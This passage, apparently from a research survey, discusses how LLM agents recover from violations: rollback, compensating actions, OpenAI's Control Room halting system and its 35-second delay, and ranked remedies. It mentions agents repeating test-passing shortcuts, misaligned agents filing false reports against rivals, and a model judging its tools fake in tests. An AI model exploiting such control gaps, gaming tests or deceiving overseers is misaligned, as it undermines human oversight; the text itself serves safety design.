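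After a rollback, someone has to decide what the agent should remember. If the agent deletes a folder by mistake and the system restores it, a note that the folder is gone becomes false, but a note that the command deletes folders is still useful. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) separates these two kinds of information and makes explicit decisions about when to review the work and where to resume. Vaid's results give another reason for care, because remembering a shortcut that passed the tests may encourage the agent to take it again.

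Outside a closed environment, the agent has to compensate for one action with another, such as cancelling a booking. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that do this. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it sets up a task, and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions, which an "undo agent" reverses if a severity measure shows that things have got worse. *POLAR* itself scores how reversible an action is before the agent takes it, and traces the idea to the learned reset policy in *Leave no Trace*.

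Compensation works only if a suitable action exists and succeeds, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes. A badly designed recovery procedure can also cause new violations. The paper describes what can go wrong when an agent doesn't know whether an action took effect. If the connection fails during a payment and the agent simply tries again, it may pay twice, so it should first check with the payment service. A security study that the paper cites found five ways in which saving and restoring can fail across five agent frameworks, and demonstrated a double payment and unauthorized mail forwarding.

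Few systems can undo anything. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works (about 6%), including systems that only correct a stored fact or compensate for a half-finished task. Even fewer systems can reverse their effects on the outside world.

Reversing an action may not be the repair that a norm requires. If an agent charges a customer by mistake, a refund returns the money, but the company may still have to tell the customer what happened. If an agent sends private records to the wrong person, no later message can make them private again. The designer then needs a contrary-to-duty obligation that specifies whom to inform. For actions that can't be reversed, a safer design avoids violations, much as a post-posed shield does, by holding outgoing messages and payments in a queue until a check approves them.

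### Stopping the agent from outside

An agent that has concluded its violation is acceptable won't stop itself. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop any model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*OpenAI部署AI“控制室”*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of a model in training, and raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if Control Room has marked it as stopped. This can take up to 35 seconds because stored permissions take time to expire, and OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. The system covers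 all research jobs with OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to others.

If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until service returns. The basic shield for the water tank instead permitted every action once its model failed.

Halting only stops an agent from acting further. An agent that makes one tool call per second could make 35 more before the halt takes effect, and halting doesn't recall anything the agent has already sent. Halting can also leave work half done. If an agent has deleted a database to replace it with a corrected copy, stopping it before it installs the copy leaves users with no database. A fixed emergency action may therefore need a second step to end the harm, as braking does when a car is in the wrong lane.

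### Planning without a worst case

Adam and Eiter's planner ranks its options by the violations they would cause, and a designer can similarly rank remedies for a language-model agent. After an unauthorized change to a file, the agent might first try to restore the old version. If that fails, it could make a compensating change and report it, and if that also fails, stop and hand over to a person. To set this order, the designer only has to decide which remedies are preferable and doesn't need a numerical model of the world.

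The ranking can also account for past conduct. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, agents could report each other for violations. Removing every reported agent worked badly, because misaligned agents filed false reports against their competitors. A better system kept a reliability score for each agent and penalised repeated misbehaviour more heavily. It worked as well at removing violators but removed half as many compliant agents.

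Language-model agents also need a defined way to regain control after a violation. In the 2024 backtracking method, the model resumes its answer immediately after the reset, and a rollback system resumes from a saved copy. After an external halt, the designer has to specify who may restart the job and what they must check first. Restarting it with the same context could reproduce the reasoning that led to the violation.

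The worst-case check has no counterpart here because nobody can list everything a stranger might do with a leaked file, whereas the rules of Gardener determine every path a frog might take. A second language model can simulate possible consequences, as in the AISI replays, but a sample can miss a disastrous one. If 1 in 100 continuations is disastrous, 50 independent simulated runs will include no disaster about 60% of the time, since $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$. The agent may also behave differently in a simulation. In related simulated tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

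Designers can instead limit the worst case. If an agent can change only backed-up files, and every outgoing message waits for approval, a bad recovery plan can do little lasting damage, provided the agent can't get around the limits. Stopping and reporting the problem can then serve as a backup policy, as it could in Vaid's tests, where the instructions gave every agent that option.
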